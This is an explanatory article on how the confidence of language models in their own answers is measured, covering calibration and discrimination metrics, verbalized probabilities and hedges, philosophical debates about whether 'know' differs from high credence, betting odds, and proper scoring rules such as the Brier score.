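# Measuring how confident AI systems are in their own answers: probabilities and betting odds against claims to know

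## What it means for a system to be confident in its own answer

Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. Confidence estimation means estimating how likely each answer is to be correct, so that users can decide whether to rely on it, check it or ask a person instead. The field takes most of its tools from the study of forecasting, where people were grading probability estimates long before language models existed.

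Suppose a user asks a model which US state has a rodeo hall of fame that dates from 2013, and the model correctly answers "Idaho". The user asks whether it knows that, and the model says it does. When the user then asks how likely the answer is to be right, the model says "70%". Whether these two replies are consistent depends on how much certainty "know" requires, which the exchange doesn't establish. The 70% is easier to check, because someone can count how often answers marked 70% turn out right over a few hundred questions.

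A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A credence of p implies betting odds of p to 1 − p, so a credence of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The 70% in the example is a stated probability, the number a system writes when someone asks how likely something is, and it may or may not reflect a credence. A person who is bluffing, for example, states a probability that differs from their credence. With a language model, it is also an open question whether there is any credence behind the number.

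### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of right answers. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it rates 80% likely to be right are right. Discrimination is how well higher confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. We can see how much these differ with a model that answers ten questions, giving a probability of 90% to five of its answers and 60% to the other five.

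| Stated probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If a model is overconfident by 0.1 in one group of five answers and by 0.2 in another group of five, its ECE is 5/10 × 0.1 + 5/10 × 0.2 = 0.15.

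The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half. The model has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the other 10 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

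If the same model's stated confidence is 0.6 for every answer, and six of its ten answers are right, the gap and the ECE are both zero, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But every pair is now a tie, so the AUROC falls to 0.5, and a user looking for the four wrong answers would have to pick at random. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about a system that guesses on two-way questions and always gives 50% as its confidence.

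The opposite failure is also possible. A model that states 0.55 for each of its six right answers and 0.45 for each of its four wrong ones separates them perfectly, yet its ECE is 0.45. The ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Ten equal bins put 0.45 and 0.55 in separate groups, while five equal bins put them together and lower the ECE to 0.09 for the same answers. An ECE therefore means little unless it is reported with its binning, and it also needs a measure of discrimination beside it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that did badly on one measure and passably on the other when it forecast its own success on open mathematical problems.

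### What the probability is a probability of

When an AI system replies "70%", it may be estimating how likely an event is to happen, how likely the answer it just gave is to be right, or, before it has answered, how likely it is to get the question right. Studies of AI confidence often don't distinguish between these estimates.

An event in the world, such as rain in Boise tomorrow, may have nothing to do with the system forecasting it. For yes-or-no events, though, a forecast implies a level of confidence in an answer. A system that gives rain a probability of 0.1 and has to answer yes or no should answer "no", with a confidence of 0.9. But a result about forecasting events is weak evidence about how well a system judges itself. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that the probabilities models gave for individual cases were typically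 poorly calibrated, though the models were more accurate where those probabilities were more extreme. When the models were instead given a description of a task and asked to rate their own skill at it, their ratings were a comparatively unreliable guide to success.

The distinction between judging an answer and predicting one's own success comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "True" or "False". They called the probability it gave to "True" P(True). They treated this as a question about the world, since whether an answer such as "Idaho" is correct doesn't depend on who proposed it. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50%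 and poorly calibrated. With some examples, it became fairly well calibrated, and the answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were correct far more often than its answers overall.

Their other quantity, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, judged from the question alone. To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each question and marked them. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", which pushes the output towards two thirds. P(IK) is therefore a graded measure of knowing, although its name suggests a yes or no. For the rodeo question, which comes from this work, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall of fame was placed before the question.

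A high success rate may not amount to knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with an example. A system asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks integers at random. P(IK), their measure of whether a model knows an answer, also generalized unevenly. After training on trivia alone, it had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions and only 0.606 on a story-completion task.

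For one and the same question the right number before answering and the right number afterwards can differ a lot. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, work out the relation. Let μ be the share of a model's sampled answers to a question that are right, C the outcome for one sampled answer (1 or 0), and s a confidence fixed in advance. Then, averaging over the samples:

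E[(s − C)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)

The left side is the squared error against a single answer, which the Brier score averages. The first term on the right is the error against the model's real chance of success, and the second is the variance from sampling. With μ = 2/3, a perfect advance forecast of 2/3 still has an error of 2/9, about 0.22, on the left. Once the model has given its answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and the ideal confidence is 1 or 0. Scoring advance forecasts against one sampled answer each therefore makes them look worse than they are.

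There is weak evidence that P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, reflects self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues worried that it might only measure how hard a question is for anyone, so they compared two models with different training data. One gave an average P(IK) of 0.46 to questions that it alone got right and 0.41 to questions that only the other got right, and the second model showed a gap of similar size in its own favour. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a Llama model and a Qwen model were trained to predict their own and each other's successes on exam questions. Neither had an advantage in predicting itself, and when the models were also shown the answers, the stronger Qwen model was better at judging both. Whether the forecast draws on self-knowledge hardly matters to a user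 deciding whether to trust an answer, because a good forecast is useful wherever it comes from, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to call the forecast the model's own degree of belief.

### How to read confidence off a system

Researchers have several ways of getting at confidence, and each needs something different:

- A stated number needs only a prompt that asks for one, so it works on any system that writes text.
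- A phrase such as "likely" or "almost certain" needs a table that turns phrases into numbers; Tian and colleagues built one from a survey of 123 people and another from how often the answers under each phrase were right.
- Token probabilities, the probabilities that a model assigns to the words or word-pieces it writes, need access that commercial providers often withhold, and some correction for the many ways of wording one answer.
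- Agreement among repeated samples needs many runs of the same question and a rule for when two wordings count as the same answer.
- A wager needs explicit payoffs and some reason to think that the system chooses with those payoffs in view.
- Abstention, declining to answer, needs permission to decline and ideally a stated confidence target above which the system should answer; it shows only which side of the line the system falls on.

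Few studies use actual wagers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) comes close by having models decide whether to take on tasks where failure carries a penalty.

These readings can disagree, even on a single answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five of them on models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The task was to name a secret word that the other model had learned to hide. In one pair of cases where the word was "blue", the describing model put its confidence at 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one, while agreement over twenty samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. These models are unusual because they answer with another model's internal signals added to their own, so the result may not carry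 over to a chatbot answering trivia. Still, a report that a model "was 90% confident" is incomplete without the method used to measure that confidence.

### Asking for a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, started the practice of having a language model write out its confidence. They objected that token probabilities measure uncertainty over wordings, so a model that has little doubt about a claim can still give each phrasing a low probability if there are many ways to phrase it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label set to the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 got right. The labels were crude, since an easy product like 10 × 10 would get a low confidence if GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

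The trained model was then tested on new kinds of problem. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 22.0 (in percentage terms), against 34.1 for a constant guess and 37.4 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, its error was 15.5, no better than the constant guess at 15.3 and worse than token probabilities at 10.4. The skill carried over to only some of the new problems, and the model needed special training to acquire it.

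Tian and colleagues asked models to state their confidence without training them to do so. They put factual questions to ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a Llama model, all fine-tuned on human feedback, which can make token probabilities less well calibrated. For comparison, they also sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed as the measure of confidence. On one trivia set, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, against 0.140 for agreement. Asking for several candidate answers with a probability for each often reduced the error further. On science questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065. Its ability to tell good answers from bad barely changed, so most of the gain came from stating probabilities closer to its actual accuracy. Llama and the older Claude benefited less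 consistently.

Asking for probabilities has since become a common way to test commercial systems. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 unpublished questions to 15 models and scored the stated probabilities directly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. They caution that these probabilities may partly reflect the wording of the prompt or a habit of following instructions.

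Other work has moved from single answers to agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that an agent can be calibrated at every step and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task. In their example, a single coin toss decides whether each of two steps succeeds, and the agent correctly gives each step a probability of 0.5. Multiplying these gives 0.25 for the whole task, but the true probability is 0.5 if both steps need heads and 0 if one needs heads and the other tails.

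People who agree on all these definitions still disagree about what an evaluator should ask for. Advocates of graded probabilities want a number for every answer and a score that rewards the system for reporting its actual confidence, because a claim to know doesn't by itself show how sure the system is. Others would test whether a system says "I don't know" when it should, because they think users mostly need it to stop guessing. Sceptics doubt that language models have credences to measure, and argue that a stated probability may be just more generated text.

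## When a disagreement about knowing is only about the word "know"

The philosophy of scepticism gives one reason to ask for a probability instead of a claim to know. Philosophers usually treat scepticism as the view that people don't know certain things they think they know. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Credence-First Skepticism*, points out that the more knowledge requires, the easier this view is to defend. He imagines someone who gets an atheist to admit that he can't be certain there is no God, and then concludes that the atheist doesn't really know there is no God. If knowledge requires certainty, this argument succeeds without any evidence about God. A sceptic can also make knowledge harder to attain by requiring people to know that they know, or to rule out every relevant alternative.

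Schwitzgebel recommends setting aside the word "know" and asking how confident a person should be. A sceptic about something is then someone with relatively low credence in it. Someone who is 99% confident of being awake counts as moderately sceptical, since most people would put it at 99.999999% or higher. Such differences can change what people do. Schwitzgebel writes that if he thought there was a 0.1% chance he was dreaming, he might spread his arms to see whether he could fly, as long as he had nothing better to do and nobody was watching, but that he wouldn't try if the chance was 0.000000000001%.

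When a reader of the post doubted that anyone could put a meaningful number on such possibilities, Schwitzgebel replied that he wanted to keep track of the range of things people mean by "I don't know", not to be artificially precise. Someone who says it may find both answers about equally likely, or may be nearly certain and admitting a tiny doubt. A system might say "I don't know" whether its credence in its answer to a yes-or-no question is 0.5 or 0.98, but a user should give the answer no weight in the first case and could often act on it in the second.

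### A test for verbal disputes

A verbal dispute is a disagreement that arises only because people use a word differently. A well-known example comes from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, always keeping the trunk between them. Everyone agrees about how they moved, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

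Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to detect such cases without defining the disputed word, which people often can't do. The parties stop using the word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute has some substance, and if they can't, it was probably only verbal. For example, people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer will usually still disagree about whether he used the knife, but people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may have nothing left to disagree about without the word "planet".

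Chalmers counts the leftover disagreement as part of the original one if settling it either way would lead reasonable parties to agree on the original sentence. He excludes disagreements that would do this only by settling what the word means. For example, people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should use their terms in whatever way is most useful to science, but that is a disagreement about how to use "planet". Jenkins (2013), in *Merely Verbal Disputes*, finds problems with existing accounts of verbal disputes and proposes another. Chalmers presents his method as a rule of thumb, and that is enough for a simple case about confidence.

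### Three systems that use "know" differently

Suppose three systems consider whether the rodeo hall of fame from 2013 is in Idaho. Each has a credence that it is, and a threshold above which it says it knows. Someone then offers each system a bet that wins $1 if the answer is Idaho and loses $9 if it isn't.

| System | Credence | Bar for "know" | Says it knows? | Expected gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
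| A | 0.97 | 0.95 | Yes | $0.70 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.99 | No | $0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.75 | Yes | −$1.00 |

A's expected gain is 0.97 × $1 − 0.03 × $9, or $0.70, and so is B's. For C, the same calculation gives 0.80 × $1 − 0.20 × $9, a loss of $1. If the systems bet whenever their expected gain is positive, A and B take the bet and C refuses it.

A and B seem to disagree about whether their evidence is good enough to know the answer. When asked how likely the answer is to be right, both say 0.97, and both accept bets on it at odds up to about 32 to 1. If they also have the same evidence and the same plans for using the answer, they disagree only about the word "know".

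A and C, by contrast, both say that they know, but once we ban the word "know", they disagree about how likely the answer is to be right and whether to take the bet. Chalmers calls this mere verbal agreement. B is more confident than C, yet C says it knows and B says it doesn't.

An auditor who only asks each system whether it knows would misjudge the systems. If they are perfectly calibrated and each answers 1,000 questions at the credence in the table, A gets 30 answers wrong and C gets 200 wrong, but the auditor would treat them as equally trustworthy. The auditor would also dismiss B as ignorant and throw away 970 right answers. A and B are equally good judges of their own limits, but B requires more confidence before it claims to know. If the auditor measured overconfidence by counting false claims to know, A would have 30 and B would have none, so B would wrongly appear to be the better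 judge.

Marking the answers helps with C, because an auditor would see that one in five of its claims to know is false and could estimate how far to trust them. But this takes hundreds of marked answers to estimate a probability the auditor could have asked for directly, and it doesn't distinguish a claim made at 0.76 from one made at 0.99. The auditor could also tell all three systems to say "know" only when their credence is above 0.95. A and B would then give the same reply, and C would stop claiming to know, but credences of 0.96 and 0.9999 would still fall in the same category.

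The meaning of "know" can still matter. Chalmers notes that verbal questions can have serious consequences when a law or a contract uses the word. If a company's contract allows its system to act only on what it knows, the contract permits A to act but not B, so the parties have good reason to agree in advance on the standard for knowing.

### Why the bar moves

The example gives each system a fixed bar for "know", but people's bars don't seem to be fixed. In the *Preface* to a book on knowledge, Weatherson (2024) says he knows what he had for breakfast but wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one. Taking that bet requires a credence of about 0.999999999, so someone with a credence of 0.999999 should refuse it, even if they would naturally say they know what they had for breakfast.

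Philosophers often explain such cases by high stakes. Weatherson instead explains them by long odds, where a person stands to lose far more than they could gain. High stakes usually come with long odds, but small stakes can too. His main example, from *Interests* (Weatherson 2024), a chapter of the same book, is a game with a $50 prize. The player, Anisa, sees a red sentence, "Two plus two equals four", and a blue one, "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415". She picks a colour, says whether that sentence is true, and wins if she is right. Anisa read the date last night in a reliable history book. She picks blue, says "true" and wins.

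It still seems irrational for her to pick blue. Red would have won the same $50, and good books and clear memories are occasionally wrong, so she took a small risk for no gain at all. Weatherson sorts the possible views of the case into four families:

- Sceptics hold that Anisa never knew the date.
- Epistemicists hold that she knew it and that picking blue was rational.
- Pragmatists, including Weatherson, hold that she knew it last night and that playing the game took the knowledge away.
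- Orthodox philosophers hold that she still knows it and is irrational to rely on it.

He thinks that a considerable majority of philosophers who write on these cases are orthodox, and that every family of views has to accept something implausible. His own view has to accept that offering someone a bet can make them lose knowledge.

Pragmatists and orthodox philosophers can agree about Anisa's credence and about which colour she should pick, so their dispute looks like the one between A and B. But even if they stop using the word "know", they may still disagree about whether she can reason from the date during the game, or state it without qualification. Weatherson argues that on the orthodox view, a sensible person who turned down a dangerous bet on Agincourt would end up saying that the battle was in 1415 but might not have been. So their dispute has some substance, though it isn't about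 how likely the date is to be right.

*Knowledge, Bets and Interests* (Weatherson, 2012) shows how belief can change while credence stays the same. In this theory, a person believes something if taking it as given wouldn't change their answer to any question that is relevant at the time. System A's credence that the answer is Idaho is 0.97 throughout. It accepts the 9 to 1 bet and would also accept if it took Idaho as given, so it believes the answer is Idaho for the purpose of that bet. At 99 to 1 it should refuse, because risking $99 to win $1 has an expected loss of $2, but it would accept if it took Idaho as given. It therefore doesn't believe the answer is Idaho for the purpose of the second bet, and if knowing requires believing, it doesn't know it either.

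Weatherson considers someone who is working out the exact probability of a claim and arrives at 0.978. Taking the claim as given would change that answer to 1, so on this theory the person doesn't believe the claim while working out its exact probability, and it would be bad reasoning to say "the probability is exactly 0.978, so it's true". If the person only needs the probability to one decimal place, the answer is 1.0 either way, and the person still believes the claim. So when evaluators ask both kinds of question, a system that says it knows and then gives a probability of 97.8% hasn't necessarily contradicted itself, because the second question requires more precision than the first.

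Weatherson (2024) now identifies knowledge with a level of certainty that depends on how important it is to get the inquiry right and how hard it would be to find out more. A person's evidence that a friend isn't allergic to peanuts might be good enough for most purposes, but not for deciding what to cook for them. Weatherson no longer thinks that knowledge is whatever a person can take as given without changing the verdict, since a bad starting point sometimes leads to the right choice for the wrong reasons.

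Contextualists instead explain the changing standard by saying that the word "know" has a stricter meaning in some conversations than in others. Evaluators face the same practical problem whichever theory is right. A system may tell a student that it knows a drug's usual dose and tell a nurse that it doesn't, even though its credence is the same both times. Someone comparing the two replies could wrongly conclude that the system had become less sure. If the evidence hasn't changed, the system's stated probability should be the same for the student and the nurse.

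### High credence without knowledge

The examples of A, B and C treat "know" as a label for any credence above a threshold. The most serious objection is that knowledge can seem to be missing even when credence is extremely high. *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (Williamson 2020) describes Lottie, who has a ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner. She knows that her ticket has a 0.9999 chance of losing and bets accordingly, but she avoids forming a belief either way about whether it will lose, and it turns out to win.

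Williamson argues that Lottie wasn't mistaken about anything, because her ticket's chance of losing really was 0.9999. If she had believed that it would lose, she would have been mistaken, so her credence of 0.9999 didn't amount to that belief. On the standard view that knowledge requires belief, she didn't know that it would lose either. She couldn't have known this anyway, because the ticket won, but it seems just as wrong to say that the people with losing tickets knew before the draw that they would lose.

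Raising the bar doesn't solve the problem. In a fair lottery with one winner, the probability that a given ticket loses is above a bar of t whenever there are more than 1/(1 − t) tickets, which is 20 for A's bar of 0.95 and 100 for B's bar of 0.99. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, both systems would claim, for each ticket, to know that it will lose, while assigning probability 1 to one of them winning. Williamson argues that even a credence of 1 isn't enough for belief. If a fair coin is tossed infinitely many times, the probability of at least one tails is exactly 1, yet an endless run of heads is as possible as any other sequence.

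In his own account, believing something outright means being disposed to rely on it as a premise when deciding what to do. Lottie relies on the premise that her ticket will probably lose. Unlike the premise that it will lose, this gives her no reason to throw the ticket away.

In the comments on *Credence-First Skepticism*, the philosopher Clayton Littlejohn gives a similar example without betting. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. All we know about one prisoner, Agnes, is that she was in the yard. Our credence that she took part should be close to 1, but we would still be curious about whether she did. Littlejohn says we need a different kind of information, which might satisfy our curiosity even if it lowered our credence. For example, a witness who says they saw Agnes hit the guard might be right only 95% of the time. The same holds if 99 prisoners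 instead sing "Happy Birthday" to an inmate in the infirmary, so the effect doesn't come from reluctance to accuse someone.

Schwitzgebel replied that the same contrast comes up among philosophers of law, who often consider probabilistic evidence insufficient for a conviction even when it justifies a higher credence than eyewitness testimony would. He called the problem "quite a thorny tangle" and didn't claim to solve it. Littlejohn suspects that the legal cases depend on a link between knowledge and blame, since a guilty verdict expresses blame and blaming someone requires at least that knowledge is possible.

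These cases show that two parties can agree on a probability and still have a real disagreement about knowledge, because "know" means more than high credence. Someone setting odds needs a number like Lottie's 0.9999, and the cases don't show that a claim to know would be more useful to them. But 0.99 leaves out something important for deciding whether to punish Agnes, and Chalmers's test can help identify it.

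### What people can still disagree about

If we ban "know", we can still ask whether any evidence connects Agnes in particular with the attack. People who agree on a probability of 0.99 can disagree about that. The same question arises when a system answers "no" only because "no" is the right answer to 99% of questions of that type. A user would want to be told this, especially if the next batch of questions might be different.

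We can also ask whether the answer would have been different if the truth had been different. Suppose a system declares a computer program free of errors without reading it, because 99 out of 100 programs in the collection have no errors. A second system works on a collection in which half of the programs have errors. It runs a check that is right 99% of the time, whether or not a program has an error, and finds no error in its program. Both systems should have a credence of 0.99 that their program is free of errors and should accept the same bets. But if its program did have an error, the first system would certainly have missed it, while the second would have had only a 1% chance of doing so.

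An advocate of graded probabilities can accept this and also ask for the probability that the system would have given the same answer if that answer were wrong. This probability is 1 for the first system and 0.01 for the second. It captures much of what is missing in the case of Agnes, since we would have given her a credence of 0.99 even if she had been the one who stayed out of it. Littlejohn might still object that curiosity and blame require a connection to the truth that no set of probabilities provides. An evaluator can leave that question open, because the extra probability is informative whether or not it accounts for knowledge.

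People can also agree on a credence and disagree about whether to stop looking for evidence. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* (Weatherson, 2016) describes two parents eating a salad. One asks whether it has nuts, and the other says no. When the first suggests packing it for their child's lunch, the second wants to check, because another child at the pre-school might have an allergy. The second parent has no new evidence about nuts but now treats the question as open.

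In the same paper, Weatherson discusses the philosopher Richard Holton's view that beliefs are more stable than credences. A credence should respond to every new piece of evidence, but a person who has settled a question on excellent grounds may reasonably leave it settled when some contrary evidence arrives, even if that evidence would have left them unsure at the start. Weatherson thinks this is reasonable only if they become more willing to reopen the question, checking would take a lot of effort, and a mistake wouldn't be too serious. He adds that if they reopen it, they can't count their earlier verdict as evidence.

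For a system that can search for more information, whether a question is closed affects what it does next. Of two systems with a credence of 0.97, one may stop and answer while the other searches again. Costs can explain some of these differences. If a wrong answer costs $100 and a perfect check would prevent the loss, the check is worth up to 0.03 × $100, or $3. The system should run the check if it costs $1 and skip it if it costs $10. If the two systems face the same costs and still behave differently, they disagree about when to stop, and their stated probabilities alone won't explain why.

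Chalmers allows one exception to his method. If a language has too few words, banning one can leave people unable to state a real disagreement. He thinks that in English this happens only with words for especially basic concepts, and he lists "What is knowledge?" among the questions that are particularly prone to verbal disputes. Williamson explains belief in terms of knowledge, saying that to believe something is to be disposed to treat it as if one knew it. Someone who takes knowledge to be basic in this way could say that banning "know" removes the only word for what is in dispute. But in the cases of Agnes, the computer programs and the salad, people can state what they still disagree about without using the word. A yes-or-no audit does have too few words, because it allows only "I know" and "I don't know", which leaves no way to express how A and C differ.

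### The same problem with "likely"

Systems often hedge instead of claiming to know. A hedge is less precise than a number because readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 0.65 and another takes it to mean 0.9, they can both accept that an answer is likely but disagree about whether to bet on it at 4 to 1, so they agree only in words, as A and C do.

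A table that gives each phrase a single number, such as a survey average, hides this disagreement. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the confidence a statement conveys as a distribution over the probabilities that readers might take from it. The distribution describes the whole statement, because several hedges can occur together and their effect depends on the context. The paper uses a Beta distribution, from a standard family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average confidence that readers perceive, and its concentration, α + β, measures how closely they agree.

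For example, α = 8 and β = 2 give a mean of 0.8, and so do α = 80 and β = 20. Two statements with these parameters would look the same in a table of averages. With the first pair, readers' estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so many readers would take the statement to mean less than 0.7 or more than 0.9. With the second pair, the standard deviation is about 0.04, and nearly everyone understands roughly the same thing.

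Yeh and colleagues also propose a score for single statements. They start with the distribution for a statement, add 1 to α if the statement is right or 1 to β if it is wrong, and measure how far the distribution moves. They multiply that distance by the concentration, so a statement scores worst when it is wrong and readers agree that it sounded confident. In one comparison, wrong statements with an average perceived confidence of 0.812 and strong agreement scored 2.932, while those with an average of 0.656 and little agreement scored 0.486. The two groups differ in confidence as well as agreement, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

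To correct a system's hedges, their method estimates the distribution that an answer conveys and shifts the mean to match how often such answers have been right, leaving the concentration unchanged. It then picks hedging phrases with a similar distribution from a prepared list and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. They report improvements of up to 58% in calibration and up to 66% on their new score across five models and three sets of questions.

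Yeh and colleagues built their list of phrases by having language models rate how confident each one sounded. The spread in those ratings measures how much the models disagree with one another, and human readers may disagree more, or about different phrases. Even if the ratings were accurate and the system chose "likely" to mean 0.8, an individual reader might take it to mean another probability. Writing "80%" next to the word would tell every reader which probability the system meant.

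## The case for asking for probabilities and scoring them

A number next to an answer also lets the person who will bear the consequences of a mistake decide whether to rely on it. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.8 in an answer about a drug interaction. A student revising for an exam can write the answer down, while a pharmacist filling a prescription should look it up. If the designers told the system to say "I know" above 0.75, the reply is good enough for the student but misleads the pharmacist. Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the system say "I don't know", and the student loses an answer that was probably right. If the system says "80%" instead, both can decide what to do without knowing the designers' threshold.

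Weather forecasters argued for stating and scoring probabilities long before language models existed. The meteorologist Allan Murphy wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty generally causes the largest possible loss in a forecast's quality and value (quoted in Brown, *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*). A probability such as 0.8 needs a definite meaning, and evaluators need a way to score probabilities that gives no one a reason to misstate them. Philosophers and mathematicians defined that meaning in terms of betting in the 1920s and 1930s, and the scoring method came from the US Weather Bureau in 1950.

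### From credence to odds

Suppose someone with a credence of p in a claim stakes $a on it and wins $b if it is true. Their expected gain is:

p × b − (1 − p) × a

This is zero when a/b = p/(1 − p), so the fair odds are p to 1 − p. Conversely, fair odds of a to b correspond to a credence of a/(a + b). A credence of 0.8 gives 4 to 1, 0.99 gives 99 to 1 and 0.999 gives 999 to 1. The step from 0.99 to 0.999 is less than one percentage point, but it should make someone willing to risk about ten times as much for the same prize.

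The same bet can take the form of a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Someone who pays t dollars for the ticket risks t to win 1 − t, so their expected gain is p − t, where p is their credence in the claim. They should buy whenever t is less than p.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring belief by betting in a 1926 essay. Williamson credits that essay with the traditional definition of credence in terms of betting behaviour. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti connected betting prices to the laws of probability. Nau proves a general version of de Finetti's theorem in *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*: either a person's betting probabilities obey those laws, or an opponent can bet against that person and be sure of winning.

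One bet gives little information about a system's credence. If the system buys the ticket at 75 cents, its credence is above 0.75, but it could be 0.76 or 0.9999. More offers narrow the range. Suppose the first price is 50 cents and each later price is the midpoint of the remaining range. A system with a credence of 0.97 buys at 50, 75, 87.5, 93.75 and about 96.9 cents, then refuses at about 98.4 and 97.7. Those seven replies show that its credence is between about 0.969 and 0.977, and ten would narrow the range to about 0.001.

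Each price depends on the previous reply, so a bettor who noticed this could refuse the early tickets to get cheaper ones later. Economists avoid this by fixing a list of prices in advance. The person says for each price whether they would buy, and then a random draw selects the one price that counts. Since the replies can't influence the draw, the person does best to answer for each price as if it were the only one. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, includes price lists in a catalogue of methods for eliciting beliefs, such as people's beliefs about their own quiz scores.

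A person could save time by stating a single number and agreeing to buy at every price below it. Their credence is the best number to state, since they would miss good tickets if they stated a lower one and buy bad tickets if they stated a higher one. The price list is then a way of paying people for the probabilities they state.

### The Brier score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted one that forecasters couldn't game. He complained that under existing systems, a forecaster might find it easier to work out which forecast would score well than to analyse the weather, and so predict something other than what he expected. Brier instead squared the difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't,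 and averaged the squares over all the forecasts. For yes-or-no events, his scores are twice the modern ones because he added the squares for both possibilities, such as rain and no rain.

He illustrated it with ten actual forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale, where lower is better, the forecaster scored 0.095. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would do best to give rain a probability of 0.3 every time, which scores 0.21. Forecasting "no rain" with certainty every time would score 0.30, despite being right seven times out of ten.

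To see why misstating a credence doesn't pay, suppose a forecaster has a credence of q and states p. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false, so she expects a score of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The number she states affects only the (p − q)² term, which is smallest when p = q. Any other number makes her expected score worse by the square of its distance from her credence. The proof assumes that someone else chose the claim. Scoring becomes harder when a system also picks the answer it has to rate.

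Another option is to average the errors without squaring them. The two scores compare as follows for a forecaster with a credence of 0.7.

| Stated probability | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If a system has credence q in an answer and states probability p, its expected absolute error is q + p(1 − 2q). This is a straight line in p, so stating either 0 or 1 always minimises the expected error, and a system with a credence above 0.5 does best by claiming certainty. Ranking systems by this error would favour the overconfidence that the test was supposed to catch.

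The ECE has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score does. In the earlier example of a model that gets six answers out of ten right, stating 0.6 for every answer gave the best ECE but gives the worst Brier score, 0.24. Stating 0.9 for five answers and 0.6 for the other five scores 0.225. Stating 0.55 for the right answers and 0.45 for the wrong ones gave the worst ECE but gives the best Brier score, 0.2025. Brier had noticed that agreement between probabilities and frequencies wasn't enough to show how useful forecasts were, since the most useful ones are generally those near 0 or 1. But his score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, so someone who wants to fix a poor score still has to measure them separately.

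### Which scores are proper

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general definition of a proper score. The report, which became a standard journal article in 2007, treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. A score is proper if no other statement gives forecasters a higher expected reward than stating their actual credence, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery trace the term to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy, and the idea to at least 1952, in work by the statistician I. J. Good.

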